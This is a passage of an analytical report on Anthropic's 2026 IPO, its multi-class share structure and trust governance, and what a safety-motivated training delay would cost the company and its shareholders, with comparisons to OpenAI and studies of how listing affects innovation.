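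Private funding probably made it easier for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a listed company of the same size could also have afforded a delay that cost around $1 billion. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of OpenAI's structure, because its revenue might stop growing while its bills kept rising, and it would need new money from investors who had expected growth.

Altman says the nonprofit will still govern OpenAI after a listing, and that the mission will come before the share price. If the shares fall because OpenAI misses its profit targets, he says, "then it falls". The safety committee's powers don't depend on whether the shares are listed. A listing would let employees sell their shares more easily, and those who had already sold would have less reason to oppose a pause. Those who still held shares would see every day how much money a pause was costing them.

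## Anthropic: selling shares in a technology the company calls dangerous

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. The company filed its IPO prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, six weeks after Altman said it was an ill-advised time for OpenAI to go public. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

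### The offering and the share price

Anthropic first planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Because demand was strong, the company and its founders instead sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion in all, NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports.

The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) paid a further $26 billion for non-voting shares at the same price, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of the combined amount before fees.

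The prices below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and *Anthropic Aktie*.

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| IPO price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
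| 4 December, close | $126.00 |

At $126 a share, Anthropic's market capitalisation is about $1.66 trillion, or closer to $2.3 trillion counting options and other shares it has not yet issued.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay and index funds had to buy the stock. An analyst's forecast of strong revenue growth may also have helped, according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

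The share price move on 4 December may be more informative about what Anthropic would lose by delaying alone. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI missed its revenue targets, and most AI shares fell. Anthropic's also fell at first, but closed 4.1% higher as investors began to see OpenAI's weakness as an opportunity for its largest rival. Those investors would presumably also expect OpenAI to gain if Anthropic held back.

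### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the structure to that of the New York Times, where a family trust controls the shares that elect most of the directors. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi.

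| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One per share, 49.9% of ordinary votes in all | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |
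| N | Business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the ordinary votes no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues later. The seven founders hold it through Founder LLC. Each has one vote in that company, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to bring expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace most of the directors, and the new board could dismiss him.

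thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees probably have this say through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Once enough founders have left, the Class F and Class E shares both expire, and the trust will largely run the company. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

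The trust's control of the board also frees Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules. A listed company normally needs an independent committee to nominate directors, but Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee. The two members of the board's separate safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

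### If shareholders opposed a costly delay

If Anthropic's executives held back the next model for a year and the share price fell by a fifth from its December level, shareholders would together lose about $330 billion. If public investors wanted the decision reversed, their first option would be a vote. The estimates below combine the founders' personal holdings, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them, with the size of the offering.

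| Voters | Share of ordinary votes |
|---|---|
| Founders, through the Class F share | 50.1% |
| Founders, through their own Class A shares | about 11% |
| Everyone who bought shares in the IPO | about 7% |
| Other Class A holders | about 31% |

If every Class A holder except the founders voted for an immediate release, they would have less than 39% of the votes. Even a majority vote would usually be only a request.

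They couldn't replace the board either. The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats.

A shareholder lawsuit would be difficult. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law protects the directors' decision on how to balance the two if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A year's delay for a documented safety reason would probably pass that test. Shareholders would also struggle to claim that Anthropic had misled them, because it warned them in the prospectus that it might make decisions against their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

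Shareholders can still sell their shares. A lower price would make new funding more expensive and reduce employees' wealth, and some employees might leave for a competitor. In 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much a threat to leave can achieve, even against a board with full legal authority. Anthropic's cash would help it withstand pressure from investors for a good while, but wouldn't stop researchers from resigning.

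So the executives would win this dispute as long as four founders and most of the staff stayed with them. The outcome is less clear when other people want the delay:

| Who wants a delay | Who opposes it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and founders | Public shareholders | The delay goes ahead |
| Public shareholders | Executives and founders | No delay |
| The trust | Executives and founders, but not staff | The trust can appoint directors who order the delay |
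| The trust | Executives, founders and staff | Founders and staff can overrule the trust |

The founders and staff own a great deal of stock, so the people who could overrule a cautious trust would also lose money from its caution. The structure protects safety-minded managers from impatient shareholders, but it protects the public much less well if the managers themselves are impatient. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly argues that the arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns but leaves decisions about safety to a small group.

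### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the training delay would last "more than a month" and was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. In the same part of the filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches reports.

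Shareholders can sue a company over risks it didn't disclose, so it has a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong. The warnings therefore show only that Anthropic considers a costly delay possible.

Anthropic was clearer about the delays it would not accept alone. According to thezvi, it describes every part of Amodei's plan for a slower pace, except the outside evaluators, as something the whole industry has to do. Thezvi's overall judgement is that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

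The business plan in the prospectus makes it even harder for Anthropic to slow down alone. thezvi says the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or using Anthropic's models to build better ones, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei asked for a law to limit the speed of that process. The two positions are consistent if the law binds everyone, because Anthropic would then lose little to competitors. If there is no law, Anthropic still has investors who paid for it to close the loop.

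Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched Amodei's essays. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide than Amodei's essay to what Anthropic wants. Anthropic has since said it would revise the language on state rules, and Amodei now says states should be able to go further than federal law, so public criticism seems to have had some effect.

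### What the 80% figure means for the price of delay

A six-month delay in releasing new models would almost certainly not cost Anthropic four-fifths of its sales, even though more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

Suppose a customer spends 100 a month, and Anthropic releases a better model every four months. The customer switches each time, so all their spending goes to models less than four months old. If Anthropic released nothing for a year, the share going to models less than six months old would fall to zero after six months, but the customer might still spend 100 a month.

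How much revenue Anthropic actually loses depends on how many customers a rival can attract in the meantime:

lost revenue = revenue from new models × share of it that leaves

Annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so about $65 billion of it came from new models if their 80% share still held.

| Share of that revenue that leaves | Loss per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6.5bn |
| 25% | $16bn |
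| 50% | $32bn |

The share of customers who left might be close to zero if every developer slowed down together, but 50% would not be surprising if Anthropic stopped alone for long enough, because customers who have just changed models already know how to do it. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence of how easily customers switch than of how much a delay costs. Because customers can switch so easily, Anthropic's promise not to slow down alone also makes commercial sense.

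A delay also slows growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If sales stayed flat for three months when they would otherwise have grown at that rate, Anthropic would take in about $4 billion less over those months, and its annualized revenue at the end of them would be $36 billion lower. The lower annualized revenue would lead to the larger loss, unless Anthropic caught up later.

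The delay in November was much smaller. If the next model raises revenue by 20%, as one release did at OpenAI, getting that increase six weeks late would cost about $1.9 billion at October's revenue, or roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's market value. Chip spending would stay about the same because the computing contracts are mostly fixed.

Anthropic used the six-week delay mainly to improve its security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A theft of the weights could cost it far more than $1.9 billion, so this delay may have been good business even for a company with no interest in the public's safety.

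An earlier delay probably cost more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The pause in general releases he announced in November could also become expensive if it lasts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he has called the effects of such decisions "costly delays".

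### What the founders and staff own

The seven founders hold almost equal stakes. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, for about $280 million. Their combined 23.65 million shares equal the total sold by existing holders, so the founders were the only insiders who sold in the offering.

Each founder still has about 240 million shares. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) valued each remaining stake at more than $18 billion at the top of the first price range. At $126 a share, each stake is worth about $30 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder roughly $3 billion, more than forty times what a 10% fall in Alphabet's share price would cost Pichai.

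Employees also have a lot at stake. If Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had equally owned all 315 million shares in the first lock-up release, each would have had about 59,000 shares, worth $7.5 million at the December price. But early employees own far more than recent ones. Krishna Rao, who joined as finance chief in April 2024, holds 9.5 million shares, nearly all of them as options. They are worth up to $1.2 billion, minus what he must pay to exercise the options.

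Some of the directors who oversee safety may own shares as well. Liddell, one of the two members of the safety and risk committee, was considering buying $3 million of shares in the IPO. A 10% fall in their price would cost him $300,000, probably too little to influence a wealthy former official.

These holdings make Anthropic different from OpenAI, where the chief executive has no shares of his own. The people with the most power to delay a model at Anthropic would also personally lose the most money by doing so. They may still delay one, and a founder worth $30 billion can lose $3 billion without living any differently. But an incentive this large makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a decision to go ahead reflects the founders' judgement of the risk or their interest in the share price.

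### Whether giving the money away removes the incentive

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the December price, 80% of their Anthropic shares would be worth about $169 billion, roughly what the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth at the end of 2025. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Anthropic has promised to match their donations.

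The pledge reduces what each founder personally stands to gain. If a founder keeps 20% of a $30 billion stake, a 10% rise in its value adds $600 million to the founder's wealth and $2.4 billion to what charities will receive. The $600 million is still about nine times what Pichai would gain, although it may matter little to someone who already has $6 billion.

The other $2.4 billion still matters to a founder who cares about what it will pay for. A founder who wants to cure diseases, and believes the money will do it, has a strong reason to want a higher share price even after pledging to give the money away, and perhaps a more respectable reason than personal wealth.

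It may even make them more willing to gamble. In an earlier example, a founder who kept the money preferred a certain share price of 110 to an even chance of 170 or 60. But if every dollar buys a charity the same number of malaria nets, the charity should prefer the gamble, because its average is 115.

This argument has limits. The founders' gifts would be so large that the best uses for the money might run out. Extra dollars would then do less good, and the charity should become more cautious too. A generous founder who considers everyone's welfare must also count the harm that a rushed model could do. The charity in the example ignores that harm, just as an ordinary shareholder would.

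Employees get Class E shares in proportion to what they have pledged, so those who pledge the most have the most say in whether the trust can be overruled. They will not profit from the shares they have given away, which is a reason to trust their votes more. But most of them presumably keep other shares, and the charities they support benefit from a high share price.

Charities that study AI risk or campaign for slower development may also come to rely on Anthropic shares for their income. A pause in development could then cut their budgets just as they had won the argument. They could avoid most of this risk by selling the shares as soon as they receive them.

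So far only a small part of the money has visibly moved. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes, held 4.6 million, or about 2%, of the shares that Dario Amodei could vote before the IPO. He may have given more in ways that the share register doesn't show.

### The promise to pause, and why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic once had a rule that was supposed to settle these questions in advance. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 when the company was worth about $4 billion, set safety requirements for each level of AI capability. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that people compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without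 steering towards them.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It still provides for a delay, but mainly if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promised to report regularly on the risks of its models.

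The company gave several reasons. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests had turned out to be a poor way to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had not passed the laws it had hoped its policy would encourage, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state, were very hard for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not really have helped anyone.

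The argument about careless rivals is strong, and it doesn't depend on money. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Keeping the promise had since become more expensive. That same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, nearly a hundred times what it had been worth in 2023. Companies make such promises in advance because they expect to find good reasons for breaking them later.

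The delays continued after Anthropic dropped the rule. The company held back Mythos for four months starting in February and delayed pretraining in the autumn. It chose both delays and could have decided against them. A firm rule would be most valuable if a pause threatened to end Anthropic's lead permanently, which hasn't happened yet. Amodei writes in his November essay that "we would stop" if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely (Amodei), but nobody outside the company can enforce that.

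### The government's order in June

In June 2026 a government order made Anthropic suspend two of its models. Neither the founders' 50.1% of the votes nor the trust's power over the board prevented this. Of the forms of control in this case, only the government's works without the company's agreement.

Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price to show how investors reacted. They had valued it at $965 billion in May, and the IPO price in November implied about $1.5 trillion, counting all its shares, so the suspension did no lasting damage to the valuation. Its effect on sales is less clear. Revenue growth slowed from almost 150% between the first and second quarters to 45% between the second and third, which thezvi attributes to strong competition, unpopular models and concerns about how Anthropic retained customers' data.

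The order does give the company a financial reason to delay a release. If a government may stop a model after its release, more testing beforehand can reduce that risk. Suppose a suspension would cost $5 billion, and an extra month of testing lowers its probability from 30% to 10%. The extra month then reduces the company's expected loss from a suspension by $1 billion, not counting any benefit to the public.

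### Calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories wanted AI development to stop, while others wanted it to go faster.

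Amodei's essay twelve days later contains the best available defence. He argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are compatible with success. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. The approach works better for a leading company, and Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

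This defence makes commercial success a condition of safety, which is convenient for a company selling shares. It could still be true. Other developers have published scaling policies since 2023, and OpenAI agreed to allow outside evaluations after Anthropic did. But the same reasoning could justify almost any release, because a company that must lead in order to do good can never risk falling behind.

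Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says Amodei's latest steps go in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, not six weeks or even a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

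If Lifland is right about the time needed, the founders' votes and the trust's independence matter much less, because no structure inside one company could produce a pause of many years. But the delays Anthropic can sustain may be long enough to help if Amodei is right that careful work can make the risks very small within a few years.

Investors don't seem to have minded the criticism. Anthropic priced its shares above the original range on the day the statement came out. The shares fell below $83 the following week, but many other AI companies' shares also fell.

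### What happens to companies that go public

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is the best-known study of whether going public changes a company's research. The effect is hard to measure because companies often list just after finishing something good, and their research might have become less impressive even if they had stayed private.

Bernstein compared American companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw, which would bias the comparison, so he used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each company filed. When the index fell, more companies withdrew, for reasons that had little to do with their own research. Similar companies could therefore end up listed or private by luck.

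He then followed their patents for five years. Listed companies produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but later inventors cited the listed companies' patents roughly 40% less, which suggests those patents were less important. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave after an IPO, and those who stayed did less influential work. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

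If Anthropic followed this pattern, its most original research would slow down, though acquisitions and new staff would make up for some of the loss. Nobody would have chosen this slowdown, and it might affect safety research just as much. More employees will be able to sell shares when the lock-up ends on 15 December, so departures could start fairly soon.

There are good reasons to doubt that Bernstein's result applies to Anthropic. The companies he studied filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and nearly all were far smaller than Anthropic. He also found that the decline was weaker where the chief executive chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. At Anthropic, the chief executive's sister chairs the board and the founders can't be outvoted.

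Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found in 2017 that, in industries that rely heavily on outside money, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones. Frontier AI is such an industry, although Anthropic had no trouble raising $65 billion privately in May.

A 2005 survey is perhaps more relevant to decisions about pace. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked about 400 financial executives what they would do if their company was going to miss its quarterly profit target. About 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if the delay cost the company some value.

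At an AI developer, this pressure could work against safety or in its favor. Safety staff bring in no revenue in the current quarter, so cutting them is an obvious way to save money. But postponing a training run frees chips for paying customers. Anthropic has not yet published its first quarterly report as a listed company. The report will cover the months in which the company put off pretraining, and the delay may well raise the profit it reports.
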